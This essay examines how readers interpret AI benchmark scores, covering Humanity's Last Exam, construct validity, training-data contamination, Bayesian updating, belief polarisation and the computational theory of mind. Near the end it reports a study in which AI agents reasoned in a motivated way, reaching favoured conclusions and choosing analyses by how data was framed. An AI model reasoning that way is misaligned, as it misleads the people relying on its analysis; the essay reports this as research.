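# How beliefs about the human mind shape the reading of AI results

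## What an AI result shows and what the reader has to assume

People often draw opposite conclusions from the same AI test score. One reader takes a high score as a sign that machines now reason at the level of experts, another that they have become good at tests. Some of these disputes are about facts, such as what text the system's developers trained it on. Others come from different beliefs about what human thinking consists of and what has to happen in a person's head for them to answer a hard question.

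A *capability result* is any reported finding about what an AI system can do, such as a test score, a solved problem or a documented failure. Many disputed results concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train such a model on a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well, then train it further to follow instructions, write code or work through problems. Because they do not program each ability directly, they have to test a new model to find out what it can do.

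### How a benchmark produces a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, the task they use to measure it, and the metric used to score the answers. In GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

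Humanity's Last Exam is a far harder test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI organised it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions with short, checkable answers that could not be found by a quick web search. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, given recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Hebrew. The organisers tried every question on several leading models and kept only those the models got wrong, allowing for lucky guesses. Human reviewers cut the roughly 13,000 remaining questions to a public set of 2,500 in more than a hundred subjects, with a further private set held back.

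A tester gives the model each question and instructs it to explain its reasoning, state an answer and say how confident it is. A second model compares the answer with the key and marks it right or wrong. The score is the percentage marked right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that this scoring gives full credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", the same as for a confident error.

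In the original paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. In September 2025 every reported score was still below 30%. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 74.2% "with tools", according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The first and last scores in that rise come from different procedures. The organisers had used o1 to filter the questions, which partly explains its low score, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. o1 also worked without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, shows what tools can include, since that model could search the web, open pages and run code during the exam. On a separate test of chart reading, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. Refusals can also affect results. In the independent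 tests that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes, the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam although it refused 9% of the questions, and its standing across benchmarks dropped where testers counted refusals as failures.

This does not mean the rise is an illusion. The filter removed questions that the models of 2024 could answer, so later models faced a harder set, and the organisers had also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. But the difference between 8.0% and 74.2% does not measure how much a single ability grew.

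### Whether the test measures the ability

A reader who concludes from a score of 74.2% that an AI system reasons like an expert has to assume that the test measures expert reasoning, that the answers were not in the training data, and that success on the test is evidence of the same ability in a machine as in a person. Researchers can investigate the first two assumptions directly. The third is harder to settle because it depends on what success involves in people.

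*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and use questionnaires instead. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half (47.8%) of the definitions given for the tested abilities were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. The reviewers also show that a test can mislead even if it contains no errors. The AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on it would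 not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

Humanity's Last Exam does better than most on this count, though after audits its makers estimated that experts disagree with the given answer on 15.4% of the public questions. If every disputed answer were wrong, a flawless candidate would score about 85%, and 74.2% would be much closer to the maximum than it looks. A larger limit is that the exam contains only questions with a known, short answer. Phan and colleagues wrote in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on such questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently. Anthropic's table lists the exam under "Multidisciplinary reasoning", which is a broader claim than its makers allowed. With web search switched on, the score also reflects skill at finding information.

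The worry about such labels dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He named such labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested that researchers use "G0034" instead and see whether anyone was still convinced. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extended the complaint to tests. Machines had by then passed the measured human score on benchmarks with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell replied that the tests covered only narrow versions of those abilities and often allowed shortcuts. She repeated the warning in a 2024 newsletter post, *"AI now beats humans at basic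 tasks": Really?*, after *Nature* ran a similar headline.

Those systems are long out of date. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell again argues that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. Several of her examples are also old, including a 2018 image classifier and GPT-4. The logical point does not depend on them, because a test's name is never evidence of what it measures. Only new tests can establish how badly a given score misleads readers about a system of late 2026.

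One response is to rely on many tests at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that people care about mathematical ability, not any particular mathematics benchmark, and that many imperfect tests together can estimate that ability better than one. This helps with errors that differ from test to test but not with a flaw that all the tests share, which is why the paper calls for the formal models that psychologists use to check what a set of tests has in common.

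### Whether the answers were in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers may be recalling them instead of doing the reasoning the test was meant to measure. As an example, Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on problems published afterwards.

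New questions are the obvious remedy, but only until they enter a model's training data. In Anthropic's testing, Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, scored 91.33% without tools on mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts of June 2026. The model's training data also ran to June 2026. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and wrote that it could not rule out some contamination.

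For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These steps address answers looked up during the exam but not what the model may have absorbed beforehand, and the questions had been public for well over a year when Fable 5.1's training data ended. The private set is meant to detect such memorisation, since a model that has memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on unpublished ones. Even that comparison would not rule out a subtler problem Mitchell noted in 2024, that a model may have trained on items that merely resemble the test and call for similar patterns of reasoning. Whether to count such training as cheating or studying is partly a question about how people learn.

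### Whether success means the same in a machine

Even if the test is sound and the data clean, a reader who concludes that an AI system can do what a human expert does is assuming that one skill predicts related ones, as it usually does in people. The public trusts the bar exam, which takes a few days, as a guide to years of legal practice. That trust is reasonable because someone who can answer hard questions about contract law can normally also read a contract and notice if two of its clauses conflict, so a person's score is evidence of much more than the ability to answer the exam's questions.

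This rests on the belief that candidates have little choice but to learn the principles, because nobody can memorise a law library. Mitchell observes that tests made for humans are built on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet or thousands of books. That assumption may be false for a language model. If it is, the score may lack the predictive value it has for a person, even when every answer is correct and none of the questions leaked.

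*Jagged intelligence* is the current name for the resulting unevenness. Models do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on others that look much the same to a person. In one study that Mitchell describes, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but every model tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

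A model can also be right for the wrong reasons. The 2018 classifier in Mitchell's essay accurately sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. A dermatologist with the same accuracy would almost certainly have been looking at the skin, so the same score is a much less reliable guide to the classifier's performance at another clinic than to the dermatologist's.

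It is harder to say how uneven the newest systems are, because percentages on different tests do not share a scale. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, but the second test may be harder. Changes in rank between tests are a little more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about ten points on Humanity's Last Exam and trails it by about three on a set of very long engineering tasks. People have different strengths as well, so reversals of this size do not by themselves set machines apart. Experiments like the one with the kiwis, which change a problem in a way that should make no difference, are stronger evidence of jaggedness. Even then, a failure may reflect the conditions of the test more than a missing ability. Psychologists distinguish between competence (the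 underlying ability) and performance (what someone shows on one occasion).

Some capability results require fewer assumptions from the reader. Anthropic reports that its new models solved two open problems in black hole physics during pre-release testing. The solutions could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them yet, and there is little doubt that solving such problems counts as doing physics. The reader would still have to assume that the models have the other abilities this result would suggest in a person. A physicist who had solved both problems could probably also judge which problem to attack next and recognise when a result looked suspicious, but each of those abilities needs separate evidence in a model.

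### What two readers can make of the rise

Two readers can accept every figure above and still draw different conclusions. One notes that specialists wrote the exam so that machines would fail it, that it covers more subjects than any one person masters, and that within two years a model was answering about three quarters of it. This reader concludes that AI has acquired expert knowledge and a good part of expert reasoning, and expects both to show up in work that no exam covers. The other concludes only that the model can answer very hard closed questions when it can search and run code. In this reader's view, the same score would show that a person understands these fields, but only because of how people come to earn such scores.

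Neither reader has made a mistake about the exam. They disagree about how much a correct answer reveals about the process behind it. They therefore also disagree about how far the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false) should move them from a prior belief (how probable the claim seemed before the result). More results of the same kind may not make them agree. A strong score on the private set would answer a doubt about leaked questions, and steady performance on reworded problems would answer a doubt about brittleness, but the second reader may have doubts of another kind.

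How a reader interprets an AI result depends largely on which of three broad views of the mind the reader holds. The first is that the brain is a biological computer with flaws of its own, so strange errors do not put a machine in a different category from people. Sutskever's 2023 remark, quoted in The Yale Review, that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model" fits this view. The second is that the mind is a computer with important parts that AI still lacks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, which leaves open that a machine built or taught differently might. The third is that no program can match human thinking. A reader who holds this view can accept a score of 74.2%, or even 100%, without taking it as evidence that the machine understood any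 of the questions.

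## How two people can draw different conclusions from one score

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It follows from Bayes' theorem and is simplest to write in odds, where odds of 1:9 on a claim mean a probability of 10%:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds express the belief after the result. For an AI result, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the system has the ability, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. A ratio above 1 strengthens the belief that the system has the ability, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of how people adjust their trust in AI systems, uses this rule as its standard of rational updating. Under the rule, the order of the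 evidence makes no difference.

A belief about the human mind affects the calculation in two ways. It affects the prior, since someone who thinks that reasoning is a kind of computation will find it more plausible from the start that a computer can reason. It also affects the estimate of how likely a system that can't reason would be to earn the same score. A reader who believes that expert questions can't be answered without reasoning will think this very unlikely, but one who believes that a vast memory for similar questions could supply many of the right answers will not. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a shortcut. A model may do well on tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and want, by matching the questions to similar ones in its training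 data, without inferring anybody's mental state.

### A worked example

Suppose two readers wonder whether a model can reason like an expert, and the model passes a hard exam. Reader A starts with odds of 1:1 that it can. A thinks a model with the ability would pass with probability 0.8 and a model without it with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so A's odds become 4:1, a probability of 80%.

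Reader B starts with odds of 1:9 that the model has the ability, or 10%. B agrees that a model with the ability would pass with probability 0.8, but thinks a model without it would pass with probability 0.6. B's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.33, which raises B's estimate from 10% to about 13%. The same pass moved A's estimate by thirty percentage points and B's by about three.

If the model passes five such exams and the results are independent, each reader multiplies by the same ratio five times. A ends above 99.9% and B at about 32%. Mixing the two readers' assumptions separates the effect of the prior from the effect of the likelihoods:

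| Prior odds | Chance of passing without the ability | Belief after one pass | Belief after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (A) | 0.2 (A) | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1:9 (B) | 0.2 (A) | 31% | 99.1% |
| 1:1 (A) | 0.6 (B) | 57% | 81% |
| 1:9 (B) | 0.6 (B) | 13% | 32% |

B's low prior hardly matters after five passes if B accepts A's view of how hard the exam is to pass without the ability. But if B keeps their own view, they need eight passes to reach even odds and 24 to reach 99%. When two people still disagree after a long run of good results, they probably disagree about what else could have produced those results, and arguing about their priors will not help much.

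In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of disagreement in real judgements about whether AI systems are conscious. They gave every system a prior probability of one in six, then calculated what the evidence would mean on each of 13 views of consciousness. For every relevant feature, such as attention or self-modelling, they asked how likely a system would be to have it even if it were not conscious. Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but on some of the 13 views it counted in favour. The prior was the same throughout, so this disagreement came from the likelihoods. Shiller and colleagues treat a ratio of 1.5 as weak support, 3 as moderate, 8 as strong and 50 as overwhelming. On that scale, A regards the exam as slightly more than moderate support and B regards it as slightly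 less than weak support.

The calculation for five passes depends heavily on the exams being independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the ability, the result of one exam gives no further clue to the result of the next. A flaw shared by all five exams would break this condition. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated what happens when evidence may have a hidden flaw of this kind. In one of their examples, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, using a method that errs 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the manufacturing process makes the test come out positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. A run of positive results at first makes a British origin more likely. After five, the probability starts to fall and eventually returns to 50%, because a perfect run that long suggests the pot is one of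 the 1%.

Reader A's belief can also fall as the passes add up. Suppose A allows a 5% chance that some common flaw, such as leaked questions, would let any model pass every exam. A's belief then peaks at about 90% after three passes and falls to 75% after ten, slightly below the 77% A would have reached after one. So a reader who becomes less impressed as a model's perfect record grows longer is not always being stubborn.

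### When a success lowers someone's confidence

B can even become less confident that the model has the ability after a single success. Suppose the model gets a near-perfect score, which B thinks has a probability of 0.3 if the model has the ability and 0.5 if it relied on a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, so B's belief falls from 10% to about 6%.

A score of 98% could reasonably lower a reader's confidence that a model has expert knowledge if the exam has many disputed answers, as Humanity's Last Exam does. If many of those answers are wrong, a real expert would not match the key on 98% of the questions, but a model that had memorised the key would. Reader A may instead trust the key and consider memorisation unlikely. If A puts the probability of a 98% score at 0.3 for a model with expert knowledge and 0.1 for a model without it, the score raises A's confidence that the model has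 expert knowledge from 50% to 75%.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when the same evidence can reasonably move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. In one example, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is, and neither has reasoned badly. If they agreed about who was playing white, their opinions of Smith would have to move in the same direction, however different those opinions had been beforehand.

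Jern and colleagues prove that people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis cannot rationally shift their beliefs in opposite directions, whatever their priors. To do that, they must disagree about some further factor that affects what the evidence means. In disputes about AI, that factor is often how the model got its answers, which people can sometimes check. The makers of an exam can correct the answer key or keep some questions private, and if both readers accept the outcome, their beliefs should start shifting in the same direction again.

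### What experiments on polarisation found

Psychologists call it *belief polarisation* when people who disagree look at the same evidence and each become more confident. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the best-known experiment on this in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, the students first saw only the result and reported any change in their views on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of it, rated its quality and reported any change again.

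Supporters rated the study that found the death penalty to be a deterrent about three points higher than the study that didn't, and opponents preferred the second study by about two points. Lord and colleagues called this *biased assimilation*, the tendency to accept welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Both groups had moved towards a study's result when they had seen only the result, and they began to diverge after reading about the study's methods and criticisms of it.

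*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) includes an exact replication with 118 people online, which found the same pattern in a stronger form. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But these figures measure how much participants thought their own views had changed, and no replication that instead compared stated views before and after has found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but the polarisation they observed on the death penalty was also in self-reported change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that true polarisation after mixed evidence does occur but is infrequent.

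The original experiment had no control group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. The 2020 work added one by randomly assigning people to read different combinations of studies, and their beliefs generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read. Among people with moderate initial views, each study in favour of deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about 0.24. Among people with extreme views, each study against it lowered belief by about 0.3 points, but the effect of a study in favour was too small to distinguish from zero.

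These findings make biased assimilation much better established than polarisation. People judge a study more harshly when they dislike its conclusion, but their views usually still move a little towards it. If the same holds for AI results, a sceptic who criticises a benchmark in detail may still end up slightly more impressed by a model that scores well on it.

Jern and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether people polarise when they should. They showed 417 participants a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. The participants then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, one result pointed to a common disease in the class that the chart favoured, and the other pointed to a rare disease in the other class. The result pointing to the rare disease is probably a false alarm, so participants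 should become more confident in the favoured class. When the experimenters pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43% of participants became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results named only the classes. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. Prior beliefs pushed people in the right direction, but many still did not become more confident when they should have.

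Lord and colleagues objected that their students discounted a surprising study and then used it to strengthen the very belief that had led them to discount it. They did not object to the discounting itself. In the example of the invented diseases, a doctor who dismisses the unlikely test and becomes surer of the original diagnosis does the same thing, and the probabilities support it. The doctor's only mistake is to treat the dismissed test as worthless, when there is still some chance that it was the accurate one.

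### Whether it is reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence harder

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends part of what people in these experiments do. He begins with an argument he does not defend, taken from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone convinced that AI models cannot reason might use it to argue that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, so it is sensible to ignore it. But this person's final opinion would then depend on the order in which they encountered the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, the person would believe whichever one they happened to consult first and dismiss the other.

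The people in the experiments instead paid more attention to unwelcome studies, and many of the faults they found were real. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal and does not believe it. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he dislikes its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But his disbelief may instead lead him to study the argument closely and notice that a key word changes its meaning halfway through. That is a good reason to reject the argument, and it would be just as good if a believer in immortality had noticed it.

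People also explain evidence away by looking harder for alternative explanations of facts they find unwelcome. Kelly argues that this can be legitimate too, because how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows about. The fit between animals and their surroundings was better evidence for a divine designer before Darwin offered another explanation. Scientists likewise spend far more effort on the few observations that conflict with an accepted theory than on the many that agree with it, and few people consider this irrational.

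A sceptic who investigates a suspiciously high AI score and discovers that the questions were online has done useful work. So has an enthusiast who investigates an embarrassing failure and finds that the question was ambiguous, though neither would have checked a result they liked as carefully.

This is also the basis of the main objection. If people look for faults only in the evidence against their view, they will miss the faults in the evidence for it, and whichever belief they held first will gain an unearned advantage. Two people could then end up with different opinions because they saw the same studies in a different order, and this dependence on order is what made Kripke's dogmatist unreasonable. Kelly replies that by the end the two people do not have the same evidence in the full sense, because each has thought of explanations that the other has not, so each may believe what their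 own evidence supports.

That reply works only for people who do not know about the bias, as he later accepts. He imagines someone who hears about a man named Leopold from a single source, which passes on the bad news and withholds the good. It is reasonable for that person to think badly of Leopold until they find out what the source has been doing, but then they should reconsider. Similarly, people who know that they examine unwelcome evidence harder also know which way their evidence is skewed, and should be less confident in the beliefs the bias has favoured. This concession applies to anyone who has heard of these experiments, including most of the researchers and commentators who argue about AI results.

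In *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias* (2022), Kelly noted that his earlier argument had relied on the best psychological account then available. The failure to find much polarisation weakens his description of how far people's views move apart. It weakens his argument about scrutiny less, because that argument depends only on biased assimilation.

Having an AI system interpret the score would not remove the problem. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI agents the same numerical data with different descriptions, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents reached a positive conclusion more often when the description made that conclusion one they already thought likely. Some also searched more extensively or chose a different analysis depending on the description, much as people do.

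### How to tell a strong prior from a dogma

A person can hold a strong prior without being dogmatic. Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable to doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer, and B may have good grounds for starting at 10%. To find out whether B is still open to evidence, one can ask what result would change B's mind. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) lists this question among the techniques for talking to people who believe in conspiracy theories. The question is most useful before the result is known, because nobody can yet tell which answer will be convenient.

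B's belief before the exam must equal the average of the beliefs B might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely B thinks each outcome is. In the first example, B expects a pass with probability 0.62. A pass would raise B's belief to about 13% and a failure would lower it to about 5%, giving a weighted average of 10%, which is B's current belief. If B's belief would fall after a near-perfect score, it must rise, on average, after anything less. With the figures above, it would rise to about 13%. A sceptic breaks this rule by saying both that a near-perfect score is suspicious and that a lower score shows the model's limits.

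*Rational Polarization* goes further and concludes that, on standard assumptions, it is always irrational to become more extreme in a way one could have predicted, though the paper later rejects some of those assumptions. Even Jern and colleagues, who defend many cases of polarisation, give an example that no background beliefs could justify, in which a gambler becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green.

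Some readers will say that no score could change their minds, because they think a machine could pass any test without understanding anything. This position is consistent if they believe a machine is equally likely to pass with or without understanding, which makes the likelihood ratio of a pass 1. But then the likelihood ratio of a failure is also 1, so these readers cannot use a model's mistakes as evidence that it does not understand.

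People can also avoid updating on a result by changing their likelihoods after they see it. Suppose B said before the exam that a model without the ability would pass with probability 0.6, but says after the pass that the exam was easy and the probability should have been 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so B stays at 10%. If B does this after every pass, five passes in a row will have no effect, although under B's original likelihoods they would have raised B's estimate to 32%.

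Forbidding all such changes would be too strict. B may learn that the questions had leaked, or think of a shortcut nobody had considered, and on Kelly's argument either is a proper reason to revise the figure. The revision is suspect if B would not have made it if the model had failed, or if B does not apply it to other results the same shortcut could explain. B should also be willing to say what the new explanation predicts. For instance, if the model memorised the questions, it should do worse on new ones.

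The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured whether political experts changed their minds as much as their own figures required. He asked them for forecasts and for the odds he needed to calculate how much a surprising outcome should change their beliefs. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, and "foxes", who, as Cato Unbound describes them, used many analytical tools and were comfortable with uncertainty. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs only 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved the wrong way. If reader A updated like a hedgehog, the exam result that should have raised A's confidence from 50% to 80% would raise it only to about 56%. Tetlock's experts also tended to work out their odds as if their own view of the world were correct, without asking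 how likely the event would be if it were wrong, which is the question A and B disagree on.

A person's past predictions provide a further check. A summary of a talk by Tetlock from the Long Now Foundation (2007) advises forecasters to "keep brutally honest score". This is especially useful in disputes about AI because sceptics may overlook that anyone who dismisses a test as easy to game ought to have predicted a high score on it. B, who thinks the exam is easy to pass without the ability, gives the model a 62% chance of passing, while A gives it only 50%. If the pass astonished B, then B did not believe the 0.6 figure beforehand.

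One result can't settle which reader has the better assumptions. The single pass favours B, who thought it more likely, but five passes in a row favour A, whose assumptions gave that run a probability of about 16%, compared with about 10% on B's. More results would distinguish between them more clearly, as long as their predictions differ. If two people expect the same scores and disagree only about whether a machine that earns them understands anything, the scores will never favour one over the other.

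## The view that the mind is a biological computer

The *computational theory of mind* is the view that thinking is a kind of computation that the brain performs. Its supporters mean this literally. According to *The Computational Theory of Mind* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard reasoning, decision-making and problem solving as computations, just as long division is one. They do not have to believe that a brain resembles a laptop, which runs whatever program its owner installs. A brain could compute without being programmable in that way.

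Many supporters also accept *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief, a memory or a pain because of the job it does in the system it belongs to. On this view, a pain is whatever state is usually caused by injury and makes a creature distressed and eager to get away. The philosopher Jerry Fodor insisted on keeping the two views apart, because the computational view is about mental processes and functionalism is about mental states. Someone can think that reasoning is computation and still doubt that a state's job is all that makes it a pain.

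Both views go well beyond the claim that a computer could simulate a brain. Meteorologists simulate storms without concluding that storms are computations. Similarly, someone could believe that a detailed enough brain simulation would predict every word a person says, and still deny that the simulation thinks. The philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of the idea that programs can understand, took this position.

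### Why the material might not matter

The classic argument for functionalism is that minds are *multiply realisable*, meaning that very different physical systems could be in the same mental state. Hilary Putnam used it in the 1960s against philosophers who held that each kind of mental state is a particular kind of brain state. If pain is a state of human neurons, then a Martian with a silicon body cannot be in pain, even if it recoils from injury and complains about it. That conclusion seems wrong, so pain must be something that humans and Martians can share, and the obvious candidate is its function.

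Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes a similar example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which visitors from space impress us with their mathematics and poetry but turn out to contain only a seething mixture of gases. Most people would probably still say that the visitors think.

These examples rely on intuitions that a critic can reject. Someone who believes that only living tissue can think will say that the visitors merely seem to think. Even if the intuitions are right, they show only that some other materials could support thought, not that any material could.

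Multiple realisability also gives only limited support to the claim that today's AI has a mind. It removes the objection that a computer is made of the wrong material, but a functionalist still needs to know whether the computer's internal states play the right roles, and a high test score alone does not show that.

### The argument from physics

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends the possibility of machine intelligence without relying on intuitions about aliens. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, must be possible because of the laws of physics. With its unstated step included, the argument has three premises:

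1. The brain is a finite physical system, and thinking is something it does.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as desired, given enough time and memory.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent brain would itself be intelligent.

If all three are true, nothing in principle prevents a machine from being intelligent. A *universal computer* is one that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. Alan Turing described the first in 1936, and ordinary computers are universal except that their memory is limited.

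Anyone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject the first premise. The mathematician Kurt Gödel raised a different doubt, that the mind constantly develops and its number of distinct states may grow towards infinity. That might matter for an immortal thinker, but it is hard to see how it would matter for someone who lives for eighty years. Supporters of *embodied cognition* object that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. A simulation could include those too, but it would be much larger.

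The second premise is often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a name that makes it sound better established than it is. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church studied what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their arguments do not support a claim about physical systems in general. Searle overlooked this when he wrote that it follows trivially from Church's thesis that the brain can be simulated.

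Deutsch proposed the physical principle in 1985, and Stephen Wolfram proposed a similar one the same year. Deutsch's version required perfect simulation. He pointed out that a Turing machine could not achieve this for a system whose quantities vary continuously, because it works in discrete steps. He suggested that a universal quantum computer could, but did not prove it. The usual modern version requires only that a Turing machine can simulate a system to any chosen accuracy.

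Nobody knows whether even the weaker version is true. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics could start in a computable state and evolve into an uncomputable one, which would violate the weaker version. It is not known whether such starting states can occur in nature. Genuine physical randomness, if it exists, might be another exception. The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that the brain uses physics that no computer can reproduce.

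There are also reasons to expect the principle to hold. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes that it might be possible to prove it from the laws of physics, whereas Turing's informal arguments could not be proved that way. In 1980, the logician Robin Gandy took a step towards such a proof. He argued that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic mechanism if its parts have a minimum size and signals between them have a maximum speed. A brain may not be discrete, so his result may not apply to it.

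But Deutsch's conclusion only requires the principle to hold for brains, and only closely enough to preserve their intelligence. Brains work in warm, wet conditions with constant random disturbance, and people go on thinking when some of their neurons die, so intelligence is unlikely to depend on the hundredth decimal place of some quantity. A simulation would soon drift away from what one particular brain would have done, but it could still do what a brain of that kind might have done. To refute the premise, a critic has to show that thinking depends on an uncomputable process, and nobody has found one in the brain.

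One objection to the third premise is that a simulated brain might not really think, just as a simulated storm doesn't wet the streets. Rapaport replies that some simulations produce the real thing. A program that composes in the style of Bach really writes music, even if the music is bad, and a program that follows the rules of arithmetic really does arithmetic.

Solving problems seems more like arithmetic than like rain, because a valid proof from a simulated mathematician would be as good as any other. It is much less clear that simulated pain would hurt. The third premise is therefore more secure for intelligence, meaning what a system can work out, than for consciousness.

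The most practical objection is that a simulation needs a model of the brain, and nobody has one detailed enough. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody could ever have one, because the brain is too complex for mathematics to capture. If they are right, Deutsch's program exists only as one of all the possible programs, and nobody could identify it except by luck. His argument shows that there is such a program but gives no method for finding it and no limit on the time and memory it would need.

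Researchers may not need a model of the brain, however. The philosopher Donald Davidson remarked in 1990 that someone might reproduce a person's nervous system in a computer without understanding why the result produced thoughts. Developers of language models need such understanding even less, since they do not copy a brain but let training find the program. This answers the practical objection, but it also means that Deutsch's argument has little bearing on these models, because it concerns an accurate copy of a brain.

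### From "some program could think" to "this program thinks"

If the physical argument succeeds, some program could think, but it does not follow that any program now running does. The laws of physics could allow a thinking program even if every existing program lacks what thinking requires.

Deutsch, for example, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. His 2012 essay argued that AGI must be possible, but it also said that the field had made no progress in six decades. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a later talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but said that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI". Deutsch thinks that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that making programs better at other things brings them no closer to doing this. So although he is sure that the brain is a computer, he can still dismiss almost any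 benchmark score.

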